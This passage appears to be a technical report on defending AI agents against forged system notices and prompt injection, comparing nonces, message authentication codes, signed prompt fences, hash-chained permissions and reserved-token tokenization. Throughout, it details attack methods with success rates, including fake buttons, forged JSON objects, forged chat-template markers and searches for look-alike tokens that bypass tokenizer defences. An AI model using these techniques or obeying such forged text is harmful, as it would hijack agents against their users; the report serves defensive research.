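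Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) retested FATH on newer models in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, which also presents their own defence. On AgentDojo cases, FATH cut attack success on DeepSeek-Chat from 69.4% to 2.8%, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 44.4% to 13.9%, and on GPT-5-Chat, FATH stopped every attack.

Weng and colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for FATH. On question-answering tasks, two versions succeeded in 33% and 54% of attempts on GPT-5-Chat, and in 22% and 49% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The injected text led the model to put the attacker's answer inside the authorized tag, sometimes after the model had already identified the injection. The program found the correct tag and passed the answer on, so the forger did not need to guess or steal a tag.

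That result shows that whenever the model itself can write the secret value, a correct tag proves only that the model wrote it, even if the value is long, new for each query and unknown to outsiders. The office agent has the same weakness if its software accepts notices from the model's output. The agent is safer if only the software can attach the value, on a channel the model cannot write to.

### Random names for fields and buttons

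*Agent Data Injection Attacks*, from July 2026, contains the most detailed recent test of nonces. It examines false *metadata*, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the number of a button on a web page, and does not test system notices. In these attacks, the agent continues with the user's task but works from false facts, so the results apply to system notices only by analogy.

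An attacker can trick some web agents into buying a product by planting a fake button in a review. A web agent usually receives a page as a numbered list of elements and clicks a button by giving its number. The attacker's review contains a line that looks like a "Read More" button but has the number of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent trying to load more reviews buys the product instead. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, all of which number elements in order, so the attacker can work out the right number in advance. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random eight-character identifier. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attacks are valid, but the researchers had heard of no fix.

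The researchers measured how easily such entries mislead models in 157 test cases, which covered six kinds of JSON data, such as emails and calendars, and one kind of web page data. Six models from the second half of 2025 answered simple questions, such as who sent an email or what the identifier of the Submit button was. Without attacks, the models answered correctly in 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON cases and 97.8% to 100% of the web cases.

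Forged punctuation did not have to be exact for an attack to succeed. On GPT-5.2, JSON attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with backslashed quotation marks and 38.8% of the time with dollar signs instead. On web elements, exact copies of the format always worked, while four inexact versions worked in 20% to 53.3% of attempts. Inserting a complete false object mattered more than using the right characters. Across the six models, attacks that inserted a whole false object into the JSON data succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, while attacks that inserted stray fields succeeded in 11.8% to 20%.

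The nonce defence adds six random characters to the structure. In JSON data, a field called "name" might become "name_f7x9k2", and an extra instruction tells the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. In web data, a random value replaces the number of each element. The study tested forgers who left the nonce out, used a wrong one or had the correct one.

| Condition | Attack success on JSON data | Attack success on web page elements |
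|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |
| Nonce, forger makes no guess | 0–3.0% | 0% |
| Nonce, forger guesses wrong | 0–1.5% | 0% |
| Nonce, forger guesses right | 0–3.0% | 60–100% |
| Punctuation removed from outside text | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% |

The web results fit the theory of a secret value, in which the defence works while the value is unknown and fails once it is known. For four of the six models, an attack with the correct nonce succeeded more often than the same attack on a page without nonces. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. The web attack rates without a defence and with nonces are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attacks per model in each condition. If so, the increases amount to between one and six attacks. They are too small to establish that a correct nonce makes a forgery more convincing, but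 the results give no reason to expect the defence to work after a nonce leaks.

On JSON data, a correct guess gained the forger almost nothing, and the researchers do not explain why. They describe an extra instruction only for the JSON test, but a field with the correct suffix satisfies it, so the instruction does not obviously explain the result. The JSON forgeries also used backslashed quotation marks, while the web forgeries could use the real brackets. The JSON nonce is part of a field's name, whereas the web nonce identifies the element to click. No experiment tested these possible explanations separately, so an operator should assume that a leaked nonce restores the attack.

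The nonces did not change accuracy on web pages without attacks. On JSON data, four of the six models lost accuracy, and the largest drop was from 81.2% to 74.1%, for Claude Opus 4.5.

Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text reduced accuracy much more, because it damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed for its answers. Accuracy fell to between 67.9% and 72.3% on JSON data and between 67.2% and 80.6% on web pages. A nonce leaves the outside text intact, but it requires a structure with named fields or numbered elements, and the researchers think it cannot protect free-form formats such as Markdown.

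### Nonces in a working agent

A complete agent is harder to protect than a model that answers single questions. To test one, the researchers added 108 attacks with forged data to the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them on an agent based on GPT-5.2. Without an added defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's ordinary injected instructions, so the model's resistance to injected instructions did not extend to forged data.

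| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | a classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | a second model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | the agent plans before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Nonces in field names | the model trusts only fields with the right suffix | 28.7% |
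| CaMeL, no policy | a model without tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | code also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | written rules restrict tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | tracking also covers indirect influence | 0% |

The classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks, because forged data contains no suspicious command. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of them to a human but gave the right reason only once. The figure for the normal version of CaMeL partly reflects a fault in its code, which lost track of where some data came from. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence, 83.3% with nonces and 81.4% with Progent.

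The attacks that succeeded despite the nonces added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in an account history when the user had asked for the total. The false item carried the wrong nonce, but the agent still included it in the sum. When the agent had to find one particular field, such as the sender of an email, the nonce blocked the forgery.

A similar gap could appear with notices. If the employee asks how many backups finished today, and the morning's mail contains three forged notices without a valid nonce, an agent might count them even if it would never obey them. The software can prevent this by answering from its own record of notices, or by selecting the notices with a valid nonce before the model counts them.

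## The case for signed messages checked before the model reads them

A model can only check a notice for a nonce if it knows the nonce, and it may reveal the nonce to a forger. An operator can avoid this by keeping the secret out of the model's input. The software that sends notices uses a secret key to compute a short value from each one, and a validator checks that value before the model receives the text. The value depends on both the key and every character of the notice, so a forger who has read many genuine notices but doesn't have the key still can't produce the right value for a new one.

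### Why the model should not do the check

The check requires exact arithmetic, because changing a single letter of the notice changes the whole value. A language model only estimates which tokens are likely, and a wrong value of the right length looks just as likely as the correct one. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) argues from how models work, without testing the claim, that they are unsuited to such checks and that ordinary code should do them. Weng and colleagues also point out that cryptographic computations must be exact.

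Even a model that could do the arithmetic would be a poor choice to run the check. It would need the secret key in its input to recompute the value, and the key could leak from there just as a nonce can. The model could call a verification tool instead, but an injected instruction might make it skip the call or ignore the result. Weng and colleagues therefore make verification a fixed step that code runs before any action that depends on it.

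### The office notice with a message authentication code

A *message authentication code* is a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Suppose the software that sends the office agent's notices shares a key K with the validator. It wants to send the notice "backup finished" in session 7f3a91 at 10:42, as the twelfth notice of the session. It computes

tag = HMAC(K, session, time, sequence number, text)

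HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The validator receives the four fields and the tag, recomputes the tag with its own copy of K, and compares the two tags. If they match, it checks that the session is the current one, the time is recent and the sequence number is the next one due. It then removes the tag and passes the notice to the model with the system role.

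| What reaches the validator | Does the recomputed tag match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 12, "backup finished" | yes | accepted |
| "backup failed" with the tag of notice 12 | no | rejected for its tag |
| A notice from yesterday's session | yes, if both sessions use the same key | rejected for its session |
| Notice 12 again | yes | rejected because the validator now expects 13 |
| Notice 13, held back for two hours | yes | rejected for its time |

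The last three attempts are *replays*, which resend a genuine message with its valid tag where or when it was not meant to apply. The tag alone does not stop them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), which proposes a way to verify a model's outputs, defines forgery as producing a new message and valid tag without the key. A copied notice does not count, because the key's holder already generated that message and tag. Against someone who copies a whole notice, the tag has a factor of 1 unless the validator also checks the session, time and sequence number.

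The software also has to join the fields unambiguously. If it ran them together, sequence number 1 with the text "2 backups finished" would give the same characters as sequence number 12 with the text " backups finished", and therefore the same tag. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes a scheme for tool calls that prevents this by writing each field's length before the field.

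*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) implements such a check for an agent's stored memories in fewer than 130 lines of Python. Each writer has its own key, which stays on the server, and the tag covers the content, a counter and the writer's identity. The code checks the tag and the counter before a memory enters the model's input. The paper's security argument is informal and relies on several unverified assumptions, including that the stored counter survives. In the office example, a validator that lost its counter in a restart could accept old notices again. During testing, the researchers also found that an attacker could exploit timestamps set in the future, and they patched the code.

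If the validator requires exactly the next number, one lost notice blocks all the later ones. It could instead accept any higher number and still detect a missing notice from the gap.

### Signatures and plain hashes

With a message authentication code, anyone who can check a notice can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. This is acceptable if the operator runs both programs. If an outside company runs the backups for several customers, a *digital signature* is safer. The company signs its notices with a private key, and each customer checks them with the matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so nobody can use a leaked copy to forge notices.

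The choice between them rarely depends on speed. Peh uses Ed25519, a common signature method. Its designers measured about 36 microseconds to sign a message and 56 to verify it on a server processor from around 2011.

An ordinary hash function uses no key, so its output doesn't prove who sent a message. The sender of the office email can write a false notice, run it through the same public function and attach the correct result. Good hash functions make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a given output, but that doesn't stop this forger, who starts with the input. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023), which compares the three methods for a different purpose, finds plain hashes the fastest but harder to use for protection because they have no key.

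| Method | Who can produce a valid value | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | anyone who knows the method | anyone who knows the method |
| Message authentication code | holders of the secret key | holders of the secret key |
| Digital signature | the holder of the private key | anyone with the public key |

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a security framework for agents, with contributors from AWS, Google, Cisco, Meta and other companies. One part of it, authenticated prompts, computes an "integrity hash" from each request's origin, content and metadata and checks it before the model processes the text. In the paper's example, tags containing the characters 7c3d0c6d surround a user's request to review emails.

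Neelou and colleagues do not mention a secret key in their description of the feature. They liken it to signing requests with HMAC, which does need a key, and mention that a request can include a "signature", but they give no formula or verification steps and report no tests. As described, the hashes can expose accidental damage and help an auditor match records, but they do not prove origin, because a forger who knows the method could compute the right hash for a false request. An operator could add a key, but the paper gives no guidance on how to manage it.

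### Signed segments in Prompt Fencing

Peh's scheme signs every part of a prompt separately. The software encloses each segment in a pair of tags, called a fence. The opening tag lists the segment's type, such as instructions or content, and whether it is trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also include a source and a time. The signature covers both the text and these details. In the office example, the system prompt would go in a trusted fence and the email in an untrusted one. A gateway between the application and the model checks every fence and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is wrong.

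Peh tested the gateway with one forged fence. The untrusted text contained a closing tag, then a new opening tag with the rating "trusted" and an invented signature, followed by an instruction to return the attacker's answer. The gateway detected the invalid signature, and the prompt never reached a model. A single case is weak evidence of how a model behaves, but this result follows from arithmetic that works the same way for every invented signature.

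Under the rejection rule, anyone who emails the office agent a crude imitation of a fence could make the gateway reject the whole prompt, including the employee's request. Peh excludes attacks that aim only to interrupt a service. The software could prevent this attack by rewriting any fence tags in outside text before signing the segment.

Peh tested whether models respect the ratings on correctly signed fences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rate restaurants from 1 to 5 based on customer reviews. Half the reviews contained a false end marker and a "System note" requesting a rating of 100.

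| Model | Attacks that succeeded without fences | Attacks that succeeded with fences and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The fenced prompts also began with rules telling the model never to treat untrusted content as instructions and to ignore any system notes inside it, which closely describes the attack. Peh did not test the rules alone or with unsigned fences, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the rules, the fences and the signatures. The signatures probably contributed nothing, since the model does not check them and the reviews contained no forged fences. Peh calls the results a proof of concept and notes that they cover only two types of attack.

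The scheme still depends on the model to act on the ratings. The gateway can establish that the software rated the email untrusted, but the model then has to read the email without obeying it. Peh acknowledges that current models may still follow instructions in untrusted text, and expects that models will need training on fences to use them reliably. The cryptography added little delay, with creating and checking two fences taking 2.24 milliseconds per request, or 0.043% of the total running time.

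Peh's published verification steps check a fence's signature but not its age, and a fence has no session field. A trusted fence copied from last month's prompt would therefore still pass. To exploit this, an attacker would need to insert a complete segment ahead of the gateway, for example through a faulty component.

The gateway checks each fence independently, so it also would not detect a missing segment. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) link the parts of a conversation with hash chains to reveal such tampering. They report detecting every attack in their own tests, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for the company MACAW Security.

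### Permission that expires

*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) uses a signature to record a person's permission for a whole task. Suppose the employee asks the office agent for a report, and the agent hands parts of the work to other agents. A signed token travels with the task. It records who the employee is, what they permitted, which session the permission belongs to and when it expires, by default after 24 hours. The token gains a signed entry for each agent that passes on the task, and each new signature covers all the earlier entries.

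An agent that receives the token checks the expiry time, the signatures, the numbering of the entries and whether the session matches its own. It needs only the public key, the current session identifier and the time, so the checks also work offline. A token stolen from one session can't be used in another, even if it has not expired.

Someone who steals the token can still replay it within the same session by attaching it to other requests until it expires. Dalugoda recommends token lifetimes of minutes instead of hours where more security is needed. Single-use tokens would not fit the design, because several agents legitimately check the same token during a task. The notice validator can refuse repeats because it keeps a sequence number, which it must store safely.

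HDP records what the employee permitted but does not enforce it. If the employee authorised a quarterly report and the agent tries to send the payroll file to a stranger, the application has to detect the mismatch and stop the email. In HDP's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry in the record, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded a step but not which agent took it.

### The objection from unsigned text

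The main objection to signing is that a signature identifies the author of a notice but does nothing about the rest of the model's input. The forged line in the office email has no valid tag, but the model still reads it as part of the email and may follow the request.

Defenders reply that persuading the model need not matter if unsigned text cannot authorise an action. Weng and colleagues built Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a defence based on this principle, and proved a theorem about it.

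Under NCS, the employee signs a worksheet before the agent starts. It lists the steps of the task in order, and each step names a tool and limits the values the agent may give it. One step might allow the agent to read the morning's mail, and the next to send a summary to the employee's own address. The software joins the steps into a *hash chain*, working backwards from the last:

last block = last step + zeros

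earlier block = its step + hash of the next block

The employee signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks. Because each hash depends on everything after it, this one signature covers the whole list. During the task, a program checks the signature, then releases the steps one at a time, checking each step's hash before releasing it. The model proposes a tool call, and the program allows it only if the tool and its values fit the released step.

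The theorem concerns the probability that this program makes a mistake:

P(the program allows an action that no released step permits) ≤ a negligible amount

Here "negligible" means that the probability approaches zero as the keys and hashes get longer. The proof shows that an attacker would have to break the signature method to sign a false worksheet, and would have to find two different blocks with the same hash to change, add or remove a step. A good hash function makes such blocks practically impossible to find. Adding unsigned text doesn't help the attacker, because the program never takes permission from it. A second theorem extends the result to instructions injected through tool results, provided the software keeps all outside content in the unsigned part.

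Both theorems assume that the employee's key stays secret and that the signature method and hash function are sound. They also assume that a program correctly separates signed from unsigned text and controls every tool call. They don't require the model to resist the attack.

The theorem defines an unauthorised action as one that the released steps do not permit, so it cannot show that the steps match what the employee wanted. If a step allows payment to any supplier on a list, an injected email may still influence which supplier the agent pays. The proof also does not cover what the model writes in its answers. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, because nobody can list their steps in advance.

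They tested NCS on AgentDojo cases with four models. Ordinary tasks in the table are those without an attack.

| Model | Successful attacks without NCS | Successful attacks with NCS | Ordinary tasks completed without NCS | Ordinary tasks completed with NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
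| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

These percentages are all multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests 36 cases per model. If so, the number of completed tasks changed by at most three. The remaining successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini all came from a case in which the attacker only wanted the model to mention a certain hotel. The model could do that without calling a tool, so the theorem does not apply.

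A test on Llama 3 8B shows most clearly that an attack can persuade a model without gaining the authority to act. An automated method optimised the attack text against the model. With NCS in place, the model still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, but the program rejected every call. In another 85 cases, the injected text kept the same tool but changed details such as the payee or the amount. GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's values every time without NCS and never succeeded in using them with NCS.

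The protection has drawbacks. In a simulated company with 30 office tasks, NCS reduced successful attacks from six to none, but when there was no attack, the agent fully completed four tasks with NCS and five without it. Checking the signature and the whole hash chain took less than 1.2 milliseconds, but tasks took about 18 times as long under attack because the agent had to stop and plan again after each rejected call.

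An operator can also limit what unsigned text can authorise without requiring a signed list of steps. In the scheme from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence*, the agent can call only tools in a permission table that the operator fixes in advance. The agent cannot extend the table, whatever its input contains. The scheme also signs its messages, but the table is its main defence.

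Microsoft (2026) offers a more flexible version in an experimental feature called FIDES, which labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels through the agent's tool calls. Before a sensitive tool runs, a program checks the labels against a policy. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads bug reports from strangers, and the policy stops those reports from triggering the tools that write files and post comments. Weng and colleagues also tested FIDES, and attacks still succeeded in 19.4% of cases on DeepSeek-Chat and 50% on GPT-4o-mini. However, they developed a competing defence, and results for such systems depend heavily on how the operator writes the policy.

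Controls on an agent's actions don't stop an attacker from deceiving the people who approve those actions. Suppose an attacker forges an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent repeats this in its summary. An employee who believes the summary may sign a worksheet with the new account number, and the payment to the attacker will then pass every check.

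## The case for marking roles with reserved tokens

A signature check can stop an unsigned email from authorising a payment, but the model still reads the email, so its input must mark where outside text begins and ends. Chat templates do this with reserved tokens. A model receives its input as a sequence of numbers, one for each token, and every reserved token has its own number, such as 200006 in OpenAI's harmony format. If the tokenizer never produces that number from the content of a message, the email's sender can copy the marker's spelling but cannot put the reserved token into the model's input.

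Unlike a nonce, a reserved token doesn't have to be secret. Forgers may know the whole vocabulary and template, as they do for every open-weight model. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, give the exact condition for this protection:

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write

E(t) is the set of tokens the tokenizer makes from the text t, and C is the set of reserved tokens the template uses. The condition requires that the two sets share no tokens. When it holds, no forged text contains a reserved token, so the marker's factor has no upper limit. The condition only covers attackers who write text, and someone who can send token IDs directly to the model can still use every reserved token.

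### One string, two encodings

*Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, shows how GPT-4o's tokenizer handles the string that opens a system message, which consists of an opening marker, the word "system" and a separator. The tokenizer turns this string into three tokens (200264, 17360 and 200266) when special tokens are switched on, and into 13 tokens, the first of which stands for an angle bracket, when they are switched off. Token 17360 appears in both versions because it stands for "system", an ordinary word, and only the markers around it are reserved.

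Both versions decode to the same characters, so nobody can tell from a text log which one the model received. The sender of an email chooses its characters, but whoever runs the tokenizer controls how they are encoded. The provider runs the tokenizer for a hosted model, and the operator runs it for an open-weight model on the operator's own computers.

The safe method is to encode each message's content as ordinary text and then add the template's markers as reserved tokens. Much software instead uses one tokenizer function for both, and that function turns a marker's spelling into the reserved token wherever it occurs. Yang and colleagues tested 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded models on a public hub. With default settings, all of them produced a reserved token from text in a user's message.

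### Why the usual setting misses tool markers

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, split_special_tokens, that encodes markers as ordinary text, but only if the model's configuration declares them special. Many vocabularies also contain single tokens that open and close a tool call, a tool result or a passage of reasoning. Developers often register these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option doesn't split them, even though the model has learned them as boundaries.

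Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models they examined. In 33 of these configurations, which cover 255 of the models, an attacker could still produce at least one such token with the option switched on. The median was four tokens per configuration. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers, including 85% of those in the Qwen family and 72% of DeepSeek's, but in none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

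The gap matters for the office agent because emails reach it inside tool results. A sender could write the marker that closes a tool result, followed by the marker that opens another. If the tokenizer turns both into reserved tokens, the rest of the email appears to the model as a second tool's result.

Both research groups close the gap in much the same way, by copying the tokenizer, removing the table that links spellings to reserved tokens from the copy, and using the copy for all outside text. Yang and colleagues call the method nameless tokenization, because each reserved token keeps its number but no longer has a spelling. They generated 16,415 variants of control markers by changing case, spacing and character forms. Without a defence, 27.3% of the variants produced a reserved token. The usual option reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization to zero.

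Programmers can easily get the details wrong. Zhan, Song and colleagues warn that one obvious shortcut, calling the tokenizer's inner algorithm directly, drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. The shortcut looks correct in a quick test because the control markers contain only plain characters.

Filters that delete or replace markers also blocked all 16,415 variants, but they damage legitimate text. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about passages that quote markers, some asking the model to copy a log entry exactly or count the markers in it. Models answered 8.5% of the questions correctly with standard tokenization, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. With nameless tokenization, the office agent would therefore receive a colleague's bug report about control markers intact.

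### What a forged template gains

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by imitating the template. In the plain version of the attack, the tool result contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's request. The ChatInject version keeps these words but adds the model's own template markers, which present the first sentence as a system message and the request as a user message.

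On the Slack, travel and banking parts of AgentDojo, average attack success across six open-weight models rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, it rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

| Model | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged template | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 8.5% | 39.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
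| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 50.1% | 79.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.7% | 67.4% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 16.5% | 17.7% |

Chang, Jun and Lee attribute the small effect on Grok-2 to its template, which has only a light separator between turns. This explanation fits the InjecAgent result better than the AgentDojo one, where success on Grok-2 tripled. In another version, the forged template contained an invented seven-turn conversation in which the assistant gradually agreed to the request. This raised average success on InjecAgent to 52.33%.

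Defences written into the prompt did not help much. On Qwen3 and Grok-3, the researchers tried putting marks around tool output, warning about injected instructions and repeating the user's request. Even with these defences, the forged template succeeded more often than the plain attack did without any.

These results do not establish that the reserved tokens caused the increase, because a forged template also looks different from plain text. The researchers used the models through hosted services, so they could not see how the servers encoded the markers. When they replaced the markers' letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, AgentDojo success fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss, the same as for the plain attack. But this replacement changes both the characters and the tokens, so it does not separate their effects. Templates with a tenth of their characters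 altered still did better than the plain attack, so the look of the text probably contributed to the increase.

### The same characters with and without reserved tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues separated the two by running open-weight models on their own servers, where they could choose the encoding. They used InjecAgent cases in which the tool result contains a forged block that closes the tool message, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction and then opens a user message. They compared four versions of the prompt for each case.

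| Version | How the model receives the forged markers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | as reserved tokens | the attack under default settings |
| Split | as several ordinary tokens each | the attack under the usual defence |
| Matched | as reserved tokens, with ordinary words elsewhere broken into extra tokens | a control for the length of the input |
| Plain | not at all; labels such as "System:" replace them | the attack without a template |

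The first three versions contain exactly the same characters. The control is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual or longer sequence might change a model's behaviour by itself. The Matched version adds the same number of tokens in each case but keeps the markers whole. The researchers then calculated

identity gap = attack success with Matched − attack success with Split

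Each model was tested three to five times on 400 direct-harm cases and 400 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent. The last column gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model and attack type | Plain | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
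| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra tokens explain almost none of this, since Reserved and Matched never differ by more than 1.7 points. When the researchers placed the extra tokens directly before or after a marker, the gap on Llama 3.1 still exceeded 40 points. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, attacks using the split template succeeded less often than those using plain labels such as "System:".

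The gaps were smaller in complete agent tasks, where the attacks succeed less often to begin with. Over 409 AgentDojo cases, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks, splitting the markers cut attack success on Llama 3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. A separate test used a forged block built only from tool markers that the usual option misses. The gaps were 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers, though this attack was weaker than the forged system message on all four.

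Qwen3-8B responded mainly to the text of the markers. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker, which leaves the number of tokens the same, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on the others. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the attack with reserved tokens succeeded slightly more often, while success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The identity gap on direct harm grew from 8 points to 50. The researchers conclude that, without the reserved tokens, this model has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun, and often does so in its reasoning.

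Xinhao Deng and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that splitting the markers made no difference on this same model. In their test, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan, Song and colleagues reproduced that change on their own data, where the probability exceeded 99% in every case that met the earlier study's conditions and so had almost no room to fall. When they counted completed attacks instead, the same splitting lowered the attacker's success rate by 54 points.

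### The vector behind the token

A model uses each token's number to look up a *vector*, a list of values it learned in training, and calculates with that vector. Zhan, Song and colleagues kept every token of the forged block and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the reserved markers.

| Vector at the marker's position | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
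| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| That of another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| That of the most similar ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average over the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| For comparison: marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The particular number therefore matters little. On both models, another reserved token's vector works about as well as the right one, and on Llama 3.1 so does one ordinary token's. The researchers suggest that models learn this association during instruction training, when reserved markers appear only at real boundaries between messages. Tests on three pairs of models, each a base version and its instruction-trained version, support the idea. In every pair, the reserved markers increased preference for the attacker's tool over the user's more in the instruction-trained version than in the base version. None of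 the base versions favoured the reserved markers at all.

An attacker can exploit this because correct tokenization keeps reserved tokens out of outside text but lets through ordinary tokens whose vectors resemble theirs. Zhan, Song and colleagues tested 115 to 133 replacements for the markers on each model, chose the best one using a separate set of cases, and ran it against the tokenizer defence. They compared it with six simple respellings fixed in advance.

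| Model | No defence | Defence, best fixed respelling | Defence, best replacement from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best replacement was an ordinary token with a similar vector. The search undid most of the defence's effect, so the 39 to 66 points measure protection against forgers who copy the published markers. Searching this way requires the model's table of vectors, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, and enough computing power to try the candidates. Many forgers of office emails won't run such a search, but one who does can share the result.

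### When the look of a boundary is enough

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from reserved tokens in a different set-up. They gave five models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. The system message contained only the task, the untrusted text came in the user's message, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote a certain string. An injected instruction with no markers succeeded 62.4% of the time on average. Putting the model's own markers in front of it, encoded as ordinary text, raised the rate to 92.8%, and using real reserved tokens raised it to 99.9%. Imitating the markers in ordinary text therefore added 30.4 percentage points, while the reserved tokens added only another 7.1.

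Forgeries made of ordinary text already succeeded at least 98% of the time on four of the five models, so reserved tokens could add little there. On the fifth, Ministral 3 8B, reserved tokens raised the success rate from 67.2% to 100%.

The reserved tokens mattered more on some models when Yang and colleagues warned in the system message that the user's message was data and not a source of instructions.

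| Model, with the warning | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but almost none of the forged turns with reserved tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, it had no effect on any version of the attack. Correct tokenization is therefore most useful where a model already resists plain requests but a forged boundary defeats that resistance. This helps reconcile the two studies, since the plain attack failed in every direct-harm case on GLM-4.5, where Zhan, Song and colleagues found one of their largest gaps.

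Forged tool results are closer to the office agent's situation. Only two of the five models have a tool role in their template. On Qwen3.8 27B, a forged tool result succeeded 66.2% of the time with reserved tokens and 14.5% without them. With the warning in place, the rates fell to 53.4% and 0.7%. On Ministral, this attack almost never succeeded either way.

Keeping reserved tokens out of a forged system message can also make the attack work better. Without the warning, the forged message succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with reserved tokens, but 68.0% when the same markers arrived as ordinary text. On Gemma, the rate rose from 8.8% to 51.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that when the markers are ordinary text, the forged message stays inside the user's live message instead of forming a separate turn. An operator should therefore test the complete application after correcting its tokenizer.

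### Training models to respect the boundary

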